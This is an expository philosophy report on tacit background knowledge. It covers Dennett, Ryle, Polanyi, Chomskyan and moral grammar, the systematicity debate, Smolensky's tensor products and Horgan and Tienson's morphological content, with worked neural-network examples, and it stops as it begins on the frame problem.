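# Tacit background knowledge in judgment and whether neural networks can explain it

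## Knowledge that guides judgment without being stated

Tacit knowledge is information that shapes a person's judgment without the person explicitly representing it at the time. An explicit representation is a state that stands for some content and occurs as a separate item during thinking, such as a recalled sentence. People can judge well with few explicit representations. A doctor recognises an illness from across the room, a native speaker hears at once that a sentence is wrong, and neither can say much about how. Philosophers disagree about what tacit knowledge consists of. It may consist of principles, which are general regularities that link features of cases to verdicts and that someone could write down, whether or not anyone has. It may instead consist of a large stock of remembered cases, or of skills that no set of principles captures. One proposal, which grew out of the debates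 about neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, is that people judge by principles that lie in the structure of a network rather than in a list of rules that the mind looks up.

An ordinary errand gives some idea of how much the gap contains. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels*, an essay of 1984, describes making himself a midnight snack. He suspects that the fridge holds leftover turkey, mayonnaise and a bottle of beer, and that there is bread in the breadbox. He decides on a sandwich, notes that he will need a knife, a plate and a glass, and carries out the plan. It would fail if he did not also know, among much else, that

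- friction and inertia will keep the turkey between the slices while he carries the plate to his chair;
- the turkey will travel with the plate, although his plan mentions moving only the plate;
- beer that is now in the glass is no longer in the bottle;
- a left hand that is holding the mayonnaise jar cannot also be spreading mayonnaise with the knife.

Dennett credits him with knowing these facts, even though none of them crosses his mind, because his behaviour is sensitive to them. If he were told that the turkey was poisoned, or that the knife was too fragile to spread with, he would act differently. If the beer glass were glued to the shelf, he would be surprised, which he could not be unless he had expected it to come away. A creature that only ran through fixed motions would show neither response.

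That is good evidence that he is using the information, but we learn little from it about the form in which he holds it, which Dennett treats as a separate problem. Dennett argues that a brain could not store a separate sentence for each thing a person knows. People know trillions of things, such as that mayonnaise does not dissolve knives on contact and that a slice of bread is smaller than Mount Everest, and a brain has no room for that many sentences and no time to search through them. A short list of axioms would also be inadequate, because vast numbers of these facts do not follow from one another. Dennett concludes that people must have some efficient and partly generative way of storing what they know, but he does not claim to know what it is.

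### The regress argument

Storage space and search time are practical limits, and a big enough brain might escape them. An older argument gives a reason of logic why a reasoner could not state every principle she uses. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, published in 1895, sets it out as a conversation about a step in Euclid:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
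- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and invites Achilles to use logic to force it to accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant a further statement, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still doesn't accept Z. It points out that getting from A, B and C to Z requires D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants D as well, but Achilles then needs E to get to Z. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise still hasn't accepted Z.

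Carroll draws no moral, but the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) does in *Knowing How and Knowing That*. He imagines a pupil who understands an argument's premises and conclusion but cannot see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds the missing link as an extra proposition, and the pupil recites it with the rest but still doesn't see it. "Principles of inference are not extra premisses", Ryle concludes. For him, knowing such a principle means being able to move from accepting some facts to accepting others. He thinks the same holds outside logic. A strong chess player could teach a weak one every maxim she can think of, and the weak player could recite them all and still play badly, because he has to see which maxim fits the position and how to apply it. If seeing that took another maxim, he would need yet another to apply that one.

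The regress proves that some principles must guide reasoning without being statements the reasoner considers, but not that these principles are absent from the mind. As Steiner (2005) points out in *Mental Explicitness*, the regress is accepted even by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, the best-known defenders of the idea that thinking is computation over sentence-like symbols. They respond that some rules must be hardwired, so the machinery passes from A and B to Z without having to read an instruction.

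Ryle himself wanted a stronger conclusion. He dismissed as a "shuffle" the suggestion that the untaught reasoner knows the logician's formulas "implicitly", since a fool might have all that implicit knowledge and still not know how to use it. The objection is strong against a hidden proposition that someone must still apply, but much weaker against a principle built into the transition itself, because then there is no further step at which the fool could go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* discusses more recent attempts to save the hidden propositions, by Jason Stanley and by John Bengson and Marc Moffett. On these proposals, knowing a proposition can shape behaviour without any deliberation, so no regress starts. The *Supplement* replies on Ryle's behalf by asking what the proposition is then needed for. Anyone who thinks that unstated principles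 guide judgment, whatever form those principles take, can fairly be asked to show that they explain something the bare skill does not.

### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, came to the subject from the practice of science. *The Tacit Dimension* begins from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi had already worked through the examples in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), an article for physicists. Someone who can ride a bicycle may have no idea how he keeps his balance, or an entirely wrong idea, and still cycle happily. Recognising a face is similar. Any description we can give of a friend fits millions of other people, yet we could tell her from all of them at a glance. The British police of the time helped witnesses assemble a likeness from a file of 550 facial features, and even then the likeness was only one clue among others.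 Medical students learn lists of symptoms from textbooks but can't use them until they have practised at the bedside.

He also cited experiments. Psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon anticipated a shock when one of those syllables appeared, but when asked which syllables these were, they picked the wrong ones.

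Polanyi explains such cases by distinguishing attending to a thing from relying on it. A batsman attends to the ball and relies on his grip of the bat, and if he looks at the bat he misses the stroke. We often cannot specify what we rely on in this way, and for Polanyi that is what makes it tacit. This report uses "tacit" more broadly, to include facts that a person could state if asked but that guide judgment without being brought up. Neither sense is the same as "unconscious". Polanyi's skier on a fast descent feels himself steering each limb but cannot say which principles keep him upright. Conversely, Steiner notes that the visual system probably represents a great deal explicitly that never reaches consciousness.

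Polanyi's examples of what people "cannot tell" show that a person is unable to state a principle at a given time, but they do not establish that no statement of it exists. He grants that a person could readily observe the shock syllables once someone identified them, and that motion studies can discover some of the muscular acts that make up a skill. He adds that such studies are always incomplete, since they leave out the knack of coordinating these acts. Ryle, despite his hostility to hidden propositions, thought it always possible in principle to say why a skilled person tends to succeed. Logicians did this for reasoning, long after people had begun to reason.

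### Four ways a judgment can agree with a principle

A judgment can come to agree with a fact or principle in quite different ways, and much of the later argument depends on distinguishing them.

The principle or fact may be explicit. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) gives the example of a question-answering program with a database. When a user asks for the capital of France, the program finds the sentence "Paris is the capital of France", which is stored as a separate item, and uses it to produce the answer.

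A person may also have a belief stored but not currently in mind. Americans know that Thanksgiving falls on a Thursday, but few of them are thinking of it while they make a sandwich. If the belief becomes relevant, it will come to mind and then behave like any other conscious thought. Philosophers call such a state dispositional. In *Barvna osvetlitev*, a Slovenian article that also uses Dennett's snack example, Potrč (2023) distinguishes it from what he calls morphological content. This is information in the mind's standing structure that has its effect without ever becoming conscious.

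Tacit knowledge guides a judgment as it is made, without appearing as a separate thought. If linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky are right, an English speaker who balks at "the dogs barks" is relying on a pattern of subject-verb agreement, although she may be unable to state the pattern and does not call any rule to mind when she balks.

Finally, the judgment may merely conform to a rule. Budding imagines a network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs without a mistake. Its verdicts match the rule that pointy ears mean a cat and floppy ears a dog, but they may match equally well the rule that slitted pupils mean a cat and round pupils a dog. Matching either rule doesn't show how the network reaches its verdicts.

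These are roles that a fact plays in a particular judgment, so the same fact can play different roles in different judgments. Dennett's knowledge that the beer is no longer in the bottle would become explicit if he had to explain pouring to a small child. Asking people afterwards is a poor test of which role a fact played. Everyone agrees immediately that mayonnaise does not dissolve knives, but a person may well work that out only when asked, without having known it in any form before.

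### How a network holds what it has learned

A database makes explicit knowledge easy to picture. For tacit knowledge the usual picture is a connectionist model, which is a network of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Each unit has an activation, a number that lasts only while the network deals with one input. Each connection has a weight, a number that training sets and that stays in place afterwards. To find its own activation, a unit multiplies each activation that reaches it by the weight on that connection and adds up the results. (Most networks then bend the sum with a further function, which the example below leaves out.)

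To train a network, the trainer presents an input, compares the output with the desired one, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the difference. In the simplest version, the change in a weight equals a small constant times the error at the output unit times the activation at the input unit.

Take a network with four input units and two output units, and so eight connections. It is to store two associations. The input P = (1, 1, −1, −1) should produce (1, −1), and the input Q = (1, −1, 1, −1) should produce (1, 1). The following weights do it, with one row for each output unit:

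| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Output 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

For P, the sums are:

- Output 1: (0.5 × 1) + (0 × 1) + (0 × −1) + (−0.5 × −1) = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1
- Output 2: (0 × 1) + (−0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × −1) + (0 × −1) = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1

For Q:

- Output 1: (0.5 × 1) + (0 × −1) + (0 × 1) + (−0.5 × −1) = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1
- Output 2: (0 × 1) + (−0.5 × −1) + (0.5 × 1) + (0 × −1) = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1

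Error correction produces exactly these weights. If all eight start at zero and the constant is 0.25, P at first yields (0, 0), so the errors are 1 and −1, and the correction makes the rows (0.25, 0.25, −0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, −0.25, 0.25, 0.25). The network now gets P right, using all eight connections. Q still yields (0, 0), with an error of 1 at each output, so the correction adds (0.25, −0.25, 0.25, −0.25) to both rows. Four weights double and four cancel to zero, which gives the table above. The network still gets P right after the second correction because P and Q are orthogonal, meaning that their entry-by-entry products add up to zero. When inputs overlap more, each new correction disturbs the earlier ones, and the trainer has to go through the examples many times.

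The network stores its knowledge of P in the same weights as its knowledge of Q. Each of the four non-zero weights supplies half of one output value when the input is P and half of the same output value when the input is Q. If the top left weight is set to zero, the first output drops from 1 to 0.5 for both inputs. Steiner calls this superpositional storage. By his definition, a system explicitly represents a content only if some distinct structure has the function of carrying that content at the time. The four weights serve both associations equally, so they do not explicitly represent either, although they still produce the right answers. The activations overlap as well, since P and Q are different patterns over the same four units. A network has a distributed representation of a content when a pattern over many units carries it and each of those units also helps to carry other contents.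 The example shows only that a network can store knowledge this way, and evidence is needed to determine whether human memory does.

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, extends the same idea to billions of weights. Budding describes its parts. The model receives a text and predicts the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be part of a word). An embedding layer first turns each word into a long list of activations, with similar lists for words of similar meaning. The lists then pass through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer calculates how much the other words in the context matter to each word and mixes in information from them. A multilayer perceptron, a larger, non-linear version of the small network above, then transforms the result. After the last block, the model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability. After "The Eiffel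 Tower is in", the most likely word should be "Paris". Training again corrects errors by adjusting the weights so that the word that actually came next becomes more probable. A new prompt changes the activations but not the weights. Because the representations are distributed, a single weight generally does not correspond to a single rule.

### Guidance and mere agreement

The small network's behavior on P and Q fits more rules than the network could be following. Someone who saw only these two cases might say that the second output copies the third input, while someone else might say that it reverses the sign of the second input. Both rules fit both cases, but they differ on the input (1, 1, 1, −1), where copying gives 1 and reversing gives −1. The network gives 0, so both rules are wrong. Its second output is half the difference between the third input and the second.

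More cases therefore help to rule out wrong descriptions, but they cannot show that a principle guides a judgment rather than just matching it. A description that fitted every case would still only describe behaviour, and a table listing the output for each input would produce the same behaviour without using a general rule. W. V. Quine raised this problem against Chomsky in 1970, as Budding recounts. Many different sets of grammatical rules fit what a speaker says, so if she explicitly represents none of them, a linguist needs some other grounds for saying which set she uses. Martin Davies later proposed conditions that the causes inside a system must meet for a principle to guide its judgments. Others have looked for the grounds elsewhere or denied that there are any.

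## The view that unstated principles are rules encoded in the mind

On the most direct account, a principle guides a judgment, rather than merely fitting it, when the mind contains the principle in some internal code and a mechanism reads it. The person need not be aware of this. A computer can look up an instruction in its memory thousands of times a second without displaying it, and a brain might hold rules in the same way. Philosophers and psychologists call this view "classical" because it treats thinking as the manipulation of symbols, on the model of the first programmable computers.

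### A speaker's unstated grammar

The best-known example of this view is Noam Chomsky's work on language. On his account, everyone who speaks English has a grammar in her head, a finite set of rules that assigns a structure to an unlimited number of sentences. One rule might be that a noun phrase followed by a transitive verb and another noun phrase makes a sentence. If "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases and "loves" is a transitive verb, the rule yields four sentences, including "the girl loves the girl", which the speaker may never have heard.

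Other rules must connect words that are far apart. A speaker who hears "Where did the man who owns the cat say that he was going to move to?" connects "where" with "move to" at the end of the sentence, not with the nearer verb "owns". Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 critique of network models, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, gives longer examples that are just as easy to follow.

Nobody can understand sentences of every length, so Chomsky separates what a speaker knows from what she manages on a given occasion, which also depends on memory and attention. Most people cannot understand "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved." David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who built some of the leading network models of the 1980s, took this as a sign that people do not have rules for putting clauses inside clauses without limit. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that "This is the dog that chased the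 cat that ate the rat" also has clauses inside clauses, yet is easy to understand. They add that extra time, or a pencil and paper, often helps with hard sentences, as it does with long sums, which suggests that the speaker had the knowledge but not enough memory to apply it. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since a theorist can blame any missing ability on memory.

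### Stored rules and built-in rules

Classical theorists disagree about whether the rules of grammar are stored in the head as expressions. Fodor and Pylyshyn, who answered Carroll's regress by saying that some rules must be built in, insist that a classical theory need not claim that any rules are stored. They compare the mind to a Turing machine, a device that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The symbols have to be on the tape, but the rules for getting from one symbol to the next may be the way the machine works. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine by following a description of it on the tape. The imitated machine goes through the same steps but may contain no such description.

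De Sousa (1991), in *Does the Eye Know Calculus?*, places cases like these between a cook who follows a memorised recipe, and so represents the rule, and a falling stone, which only conforms to one. Polanyi's cyclist is one of these intermediate cases. To stay upright he must steer so that the curvature of his path is proportional to his angle of imbalance divided by the square of his speed, but hardly any cyclist could use that formula if he were told it. De Sousa also cites the philosopher Robert Cummins's point that a cook may even carry out a recipe that exists nowhere, in the cook or on paper, in which case the recipe describes a series of causes but is not itself one of them.

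The claim that unstated principles are stored rules goes further than classical theory requires, so it needs separate support. Barnden offers some in *Connectionism, Generalization and Propositional Attitudes*. He imagines a network that has learned to conclude that each communist in a certain town is an atheist, but has no state representing the generalisation that all of them are. Suppose that a town qualifies for a grant if all its communists are atheists. A reasoner with the stored generalisation can apply this new rule at once. The network would have to represent an arbitrary communist from the town, check whether it concludes that he is an atheist, and treat the result as general, which takes control machinery that such networks usually lack. It would also have to distinguish a generalisation it accepts from one that somebody has merely asserted. This is a good reason to think that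 people represent a principle explicitly when they reason about it, but it tells us much less about quick judgments, in which they don't reason about the principle itself.

### Moral grammar

The legal scholar John Mikhail and the psychologist Marc Hauser extended Chomsky's idea to morality. Hauser, Young and Cushman, in *On Misreading the Linguistic Analogy*, describe moral judgment as a process with two stages. General-purpose systems first work out who did what, what he intended, what caused what, and how things turned out. Nothing about these systems is specifically moral. A moral faculty then combines their results according to principles that operate unconsciously, and produces a verdict. Hauser and colleagues studied three candidate principles:

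- Harm that someone causes by acting is worse than equal harm that he causes by failing to act.
- Harm that someone intends as a means to a goal is worse than equal harm that he foresees as a side effect.
- Harm that involves touching the victim is worse than equal harm without contact.

The trolley cases show how the computation would go. In one case, a man diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side track, where it kills one. In the other, he pushes someone off a footbridge so that the body stops the trolley. The first stage represents both as actions that kill one person and save five. It represents the death on the side track as a side effect without contact, and the harm to the man on the footbridge as a means that involves contact. The action principle therefore treats the cases alike, while the intention and contact principles both count against the push. To separate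 the intention principle from the contact principle, an experimenter needs a pair of cases that differ in only one feature. For example, the push can be compared with a case in which someone pulls a lever that drops the man through a trapdoor, which removes the contact but keeps the harm as a means.

Mikhail's rules are closer to those of a legal code. He proposes a ban on battery, roughly harmful contact without consent, and a principle of double effect. This principle permits an otherwise forbidden act if the harm is only a side effect, the good outweighs it, and no better option is available. Before either rule can apply, the mind has to turn a description of the scene into a structured record of acts, with their timing, causes and intentions.

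Hauser and colleagues say they are looking for principles "in the head" and not just a summary of people's verdicts. Their three principles fit most of the verdicts they collected, but they concede that the principles may belong to the first stage instead of the moral faculty. For instance, the mind might represent an action as more of a cause than an omission, whatever the topic. Researchers could check this by looking for the same bias in judgments that have nothing to do with morality.

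The philosopher Jesse Prinz holds that moral judgments consist of emotions. Hauser and colleagues answer that something must still determine which events arouse disapproval, and they call this the moral faculty. They are right that a mechanism must exist, but it need not contain rules. A trained network could also take in acts, intentions and effects and produce verdicts.

### The systematicity argument

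Fodor and Pylyshyn have a more general argument against the idea that a network could be the whole story about thinking. Its conclusion is that thoughts have parts, as sentences do, and it runs as follows:

1. Whoever can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. We don't find people who can think only one of the two.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it. A tourist with a phrase book could learn to say one of the sentences and have no idea how to say the other, but native speakers are never in that position.
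3. Suppose that the thoughts consist of parts that stand for John, Mary and loving, and that the arrangement of the parts settles who loves whom. Anyone equipped for the first thought then has everything she needs for the second.
4. Suppose instead that each thought is a single node in a network, with no meaningful parts. A designer may label the node "John loves Mary", but the label does nothing, and the network would run the same under any other. It could easily have a node for one thought and none for the other.
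5. Only the supposition that thoughts have parts makes the pattern in step 1 something to expect. So thoughts have parts, and the mind is not a network of the kind in step 4.

The same reasoning applies to inference, where it bears directly on principles. Someone who concludes that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" will also conclude it from "John and Mary and Susan went to the store." A classical system handles both cases with a single operation, which detaches a part from any statement joined by "and", whatever the statement is about. A network of unstructured nodes could be built to draw the conclusion from three names and from five but not from four, or, as Fodor and Pylyshyn put it, only from premises it acquired on Tuesdays.

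The parts must also keep their meaning from one thought to another. Turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris, but this inference is valid only if "slower" means the same thing throughout. Fodor and Pylyshyn think that merely similar meanings would not be enough.

*Systematicity redux* (2009) defends the premise that thought is systematic against critics who deny it. De Sousa accepts that the appearance of systematicity needs explaining, but he doubts that the explanation requires anything like a language, since the laws of nature are also highly systematic and don't work by manipulating symbols. He also notes that Fodor and Pylyshyn admit nobody has a formal logic for weighing evidence. They regard this as a gap in logic, but de Sousa suspects that people don't weigh evidence by formal principles at all. If he is right, the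 argument from systematicity is much stronger for grammar and deduction than for a doctor's diagnosis, which is a matter of weighing evidence.

Fodor and Pylyshyn pose a dilemma for defenders of networks. If a network's representations have no meaningful parts, it cannot explain systematicity. If they have such parts, and the processing responds to how the parts are arranged, the network is a classical system in different hardware. It would then show how a brain carries out symbolic operations, but it would not be a rival theory of what those operations are. Chater and Oaksford (1990) object in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that many network models already had structured representations. This avoids the first half of the dilemma but does not answer the charge that such networks merely implement a classical system.

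### Smolensky's tensor products

Paul Smolensky tried to answer both halves in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), which treats a structured thought as a set of roles, each with a filler. In "John loves Mary", John fills the role of lover and Mary the role of loved. Each role and filler is a list of numbers. Multiplying each number in the filler by each number in the role gives their tensor product, which binds the filler to the role. The sum of these bindings represents the whole thought.

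Let John be (2, 1), Mary (1, 3), the lover role (1, 1) and the loved role (1, −1). (The verb would need a role of its own, which this example leaves out.) Each binding has two rows, one for each number in the filler:

| | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| John as lover | (2 × 1, 2 × 1) = (2, 2) | (1 × 1, 1 × 1) = (1, 1) |
| Mary as loved | (1 × 1, 1 × −1) = (1, −1) | (3 × 1, 3 × −1) = (3, −3) |
| Sum | (3, 1) | (4, −2) |

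Four units with the activations 3, 1, 4 and −2 therefore represent "John loves Mary". To find out who the lover is, multiply each row of the sum by the lover role, entry by entry, and add up:

- Row 1: (3 × 1) + (1 × 1) = 4
- Row 2: (4 × 1) + (−2 × 1) = 2

Dividing the result, (4, 2), by 2, which is the sum of the squares of the numbers in the role, gives John's list, (2, 1). Mary's list adds nothing to the result because the two roles are orthogonal. The loved role gives (2, 6) in the same way, and half of that is Mary's list. "Mary loves John" uses the same lists on the same four units, but the activations are 3, −1, 4 and 2.

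Overlapping roles cause errors. If the loved role were (1, 0), the rows of the sum would be (3, 2) and (4, 1), and the same procedure would give (2.5, 2.5) for the lover, which is John plus half of Mary. Smolensky proves that the size of the intrusion is the cosine of the angle between the roles, multiplied by the length of the intruding role and divided by the length of the role being read. Here the intrusion is 0.5. He also proves that exact recovery is still possible if the roles are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Reading a role exactly then requires a different list, one that gives 1 when multiplied with that role and 0 with every other. For the lover role, that list is (0, 1), and it gives (2, 1) again.

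When there are more roles than the units can keep independent, the fillers gradually blur into one another, whereas a memory with a fixed number of slots has no room for another item once it is full. Smolensky wants the network to process the whole pattern in parallel, under many constraints that can each be violated slightly. Symbolic rules would describe such processing only approximately. He does not want the network to imitate a program that applies symbolic rules one after another, because he thinks it would be as brittle as the original program.

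Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, reply that the constituents in this scheme have no causal effects. In a classical system, a symbol for John is present whenever the thought that John loves Mary is present, and it can affect what happens next. In the network, only the four activations, 3, 1, 4 and −2, can do so, and John's (2, 1) is not among them. Smolensky himself had made a similar point in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, where he remarks that the step-by-step building of complex representations "is done by the analyst, not necessarily by the network".

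This conclusion seems premature. A further unit could receive the four activations through weights of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. It would take the value 2 for "John loves Mary" and 1 for "Mary loves John", which is the first number in the lover's list in each case. Later processing can therefore depend on who the lover is, even though no complete symbol for the lover occurs separately. Whether this means that a constituent has a causal effect depends on whether a constituent must be a separate item, which the two sides dispute.

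Fodor and McLaughlin also object that Smolensky shows only that a network can be systematic, not why minds always are. This objection is harder to meet, because a network with different codes could represent one of the two thoughts and not the other. It also applies to some extent to symbol systems. A grammar could let "John" appear only before the verb, so having parts does not guarantee systematicity. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* holds that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails but that their conclusion survives the proposed counterexamples, including Smolensky's.

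### What the view predicts

If principles are stored rules, each is a separate item that a person either has or lacks. Learning or brain damage could add or remove one without changing the others. Someone who lost the intention principle should stop distinguishing means from side effects in every kind of case, but should still judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions.

Hauser and colleagues point to patients with writing disorders, some of whom have trouble only with vowels and others only with consonants. Their evidence about moral judgment is less clear. They studied six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain that links emotion to decisions. These patients were more willing than the comparison groups to approve of acts such as throwing a man off a bridge to save five people, but they differed only on difficult dilemmas of this personal,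 emotional kind. Hauser and colleagues think the damage probably changed the input to the moral faculty, so the result is not evidence that the patients had lost a rule.

A stored rule should also apply in the same way whatever the subject. A person who can draw a certain kind of inference about turtles should be able to draw it about Ferraris. She may fail when the premises are too long to remember, but changing the subject should make no difference unless another rule applies to the new subject. If her ability varied with the subject even when she had extra time and paper, that would count against the view.

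Discrete rules can produce graded judgments because, as Fodor and Pylyshyn note, several rules can be active at once and a rule can apply more or less strongly. Graded judgments therefore don't refute the view that the mind encodes rules. Exceptions don't settle the question either, although many classical theories attribute them to a separate cause, as in the long dispute over how people form the English past tense. A better test is to change the mechanism behind one judgment and see whether all the other judgments under the same rule also change.

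## The view that principles are built into a network's structure

The network that stored P and Q gave the right answers although it contained no statement of either association. The philosophers Terry Horgan and John Tienson based a theory of human judgment on networks of this kind. They agree with Fodor and Pylyshyn that thoughts have parts and that thinking depends on how those parts are arranged, but they deny that the mind moves from one thought to the next by running a program, whether stored or built in. On their view, learning shapes the whole system, and that shape embodies most of what a person knows, including any principles she relies on. They call knowledge held this way morphological content, after the Greek word for form.

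### Iceberg epistemology

Horgan worked out what this means for the theory of knowledge with David Henderson, under the name "iceberg epistemology". A person's conscious grounds for a belief are the visible tip, and a much larger body of information supports the belief from below. Horgan gives four conditions that this hidden information meets:

- It contributes to the justification of the belief, as part of the person's evidence taken as a whole.
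- It is implicit in the standing structure of her cognitive system.
- It does not become explicit while she forms the belief.
- It still figures in the causal explanation of why she formed it.

Suppose a woman sees her neighbour's car in his drive and concludes that he is at home. She knows that he drives to work, that nobody else uses the car and that he is not on holiday, but she does not think about any of this. If she had heard that he had flown to Spain, she would not have concluded this.

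Each condition excludes another way a fact might be connected with her belief. A good mood might make her readier to believe things, but it is not evidence about the neighbour. A note about his travel dates on her kitchen calendar is evidence, but it is not part of her mind. If she stopped to recall that he takes a taxi to the airport, that fact would be explicit. She may also know that he has a cold, which is a reason to expect him at home, but if she would have reached her conclusion in the same way without knowing it, that knowledge does not help explain her belief.

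The causal condition matters because having good evidence for a belief is different from holding it because of that evidence. The woman might have enough evidence to conclude that the neighbour is at home but believe it only because she read in her horoscope that she would have company.

Henderson and Horgan (2000), in *Iceberg epistemology*, point out that theories of justification make assumptions about what minds can and should do. If a theory required people to review all their evidence consciously, and no human mind could do that, hardly any belief would be justified. Henderson and Horgan therefore want epistemology to study everything in people's psychology that bears on justification, not only what they can consciously consider. People may be able to reach much of it only in part and piece by piece, according to a later chapter's abstract on PhilPeople. The woman could mention the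 holiday if asked, but she could not survey everything her conclusion depends on.

### A landscape shaped by learning

Horgan and Tienson (1994), in *A nonclassical framework for cognitive science*, adapt a scheme that the vision scientist David Marr devised for classical theories. Marr asked what function a mind computes, what algorithm computes it, and what physical machinery carries out the algorithm. Horgan and Tienson replace the algorithm with the mathematics of dynamical systems, which describes how a system's state changes over time. They suggest that a brain may be able to think systematically, and to cope with problems of relevance that classical theories have not solved, because it is a dynamical system.

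The state of a network at a given moment is the list of its units' activations. A network with a thousand units has a state space of a thousand dimensions, and its current state is one point in that space. We can picture the space as hilly ground and the state as a ball that rolls downhill. An input sets the ball's starting position, and the valley where it comes to rest is the network's answer. The weights determine the slopes, and learning changes the slopes by changing the weights.

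A type of memory network that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982 gives the picture an exact meaning. Take four units, each of which is either 1 or −1, with a connection between every two of them. To store P = (1, 1, −1, −1), set the weight between any two units to the product of their values in P. To find the height of a state, multiply each of the six weights by the activations of the two units it connects, add up the results and reverse the sign. To store Q = (1, −1, 1, −1) as well, add the products of its values to the same weights. Four of the weights then cancel to zero, while the weight between units 1 and 4 and the weight between units 2 and 3 become −2. The heights of three states change as follows:

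| State | Height with P stored | Height with P and Q stored |
|---|---|---|
| P: (1, 1, −1, −1) | −6 | −4 |
| Q: (1, −1, 1, −1) | 2 | −4 |
| Start: (1, 1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 |

The units update one at a time. Each computes its weighted sum as in the earlier network, then becomes 1 if the sum is positive or −1 if it is negative. When the network has stored only P, the third unit of the starting state receives (−1 × 1) + (−1 × 1) + (1 × −1) = −3, so it switches to −1. The other units keep their values, so the network always ends in P.

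Once the network has also stored Q, the starting state lies between two equally deep valleys. The network goes to P if the third unit updates first and to Q if the second does. Learning Q has changed where the network can end up from the same starting state, although the network never looks Q up. Information can thus have an effect without first becoming explicit.

Human knowledge would make a far more complicated landscape. *Zero Point Content* (Potrč, 2020) describes a cognitive state as a point with no dimensions, whose content gets its richness from the surrounding landscape, both near and far. For example, a detective and a neighbor can both notice that the car is in the drive, but the thought leads them to different further thoughts because they have learned different things.

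A computer running a program also moves through a space of possible states, so the landscape picture alone does not distinguish this view from the classical one. The two views differ in where they place background knowledge. A classical program keeps it in a database, which is part of the state, and has to fetch an item before using it. In the network, the knowledge is in the slopes of the landscape, so every movement of the state already reflects it.

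### Laws with endless exceptions

If so much background knowledge affects every step, the laws of psychology should have exceptions that nobody can list in full. Aizawa (1994) explains this claim in *Representations without Rules, Connectionism and the Syntactic Argument* before attacking it. He considers the generalisation that a person who wants a beer, and believes she can get one by going to the refrigerator, will go to the refrigerator. She won't if she has a stroke or a falling jumbo jet hits her on the way, but a psychologist can reasonably leave such accidents to other sciences. Other exceptions are psychological. She may stay where she is because she doesn't want to miss the conversation, drink in front of the people she is with or spoil her diet, or because she thinks a bomb is wired to the refrigerator.

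Cognitive scientists have traditionally expected to remove the psychological exceptions by making the generalisation more precise, until only non-psychological exceptions, such as the strokes and the jets, remain. Horgan and Tienson think that there are infinitely many psychological exceptions and that no refinement will remove them all. They call a generalisation with such exceptions a "soft" law. A soft law does not guarantee even a fixed set of odds, so it differs from a probabilistic law such as the law of radioactive decay, which gives the exact probability that a uranium atom will decay in a given time and has no exceptions.

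Their main example is a basketball player who has to decide whether to pass or shoot. His choice may depend on

- how fast he is running and how well he is shooting and passing that day;
- where his four teammates are, how fast they are moving and how well they are catching;
- the positions, strengths and weaknesses of the five opponents;
- where the referees are standing, how much time is left and which way the game is going.

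They propose that most human decisions are like this and that nobody could complete the list even in principle. As Aizawa notes, this is an extrapolation from examples, and traditional cognitive scientists extrapolate from similar examples to the opposite conclusion. A long list may still be finite. A single condition, such as that the player chooses whatever seems best to him overall, might even cover all the exceptions, but it would only name the weighing of these factors, and a theory would still have to explain how he weighs them.

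A soft law can still be a principle that begins with "other things being equal." Horgan and Tienson deny only that such laws could be made precise enough to serve as a program's instructions.

The view's proponents themselves raised an objection that threatens the whole idea. Exact rules determine how the activation of each unit in a network changes. If we also specify what each pattern of activation represents, the rules and these specifications together seem to determine exactly which thought follows which, so there would be exact laws about thoughts after all. Aizawa thinks this objection succeeds, and suspects that no physical system could have thoughts governed only by soft laws.

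One reply is that many different patterns can represent the same thing. Suppose three patterns all represent the belief that there is beer in the refrigerator. Two lead to a pattern that represents going there, and the third leads to one that represents staying put. There is then no exact law about what the belief leads to, even though exact rules govern every unit. Someone could restore exact laws by saying that the three patterns represent slightly different things, but these would no longer be laws about the ordinary belief.

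The other reply is that a list of inputs and outputs does not count as a set of rules. A hundred units, each either on or off, can be in about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> states, and the exact laws posited in the objection might be a table that long. Horgan and Tienson deny only that there are tractable laws, meaning laws general and systematic enough to make up a program. Aizawa rejects both replies. They do seem to show that exact rules for units need not give short, exact laws for beliefs, but they do not show that any particular network lacks such laws, let alone that people do.

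### The argument from relevance

Horgan thinks that people rely on morphological content mainly because of the frame problem. In artificial intelligence, this was originally the technical problem of how to tell a program what an action leaves unchanged without writing a separate statement for each unchanged fact. Philosophers now use the term for the wider question of how a mind finds what is relevant among everything it knows.

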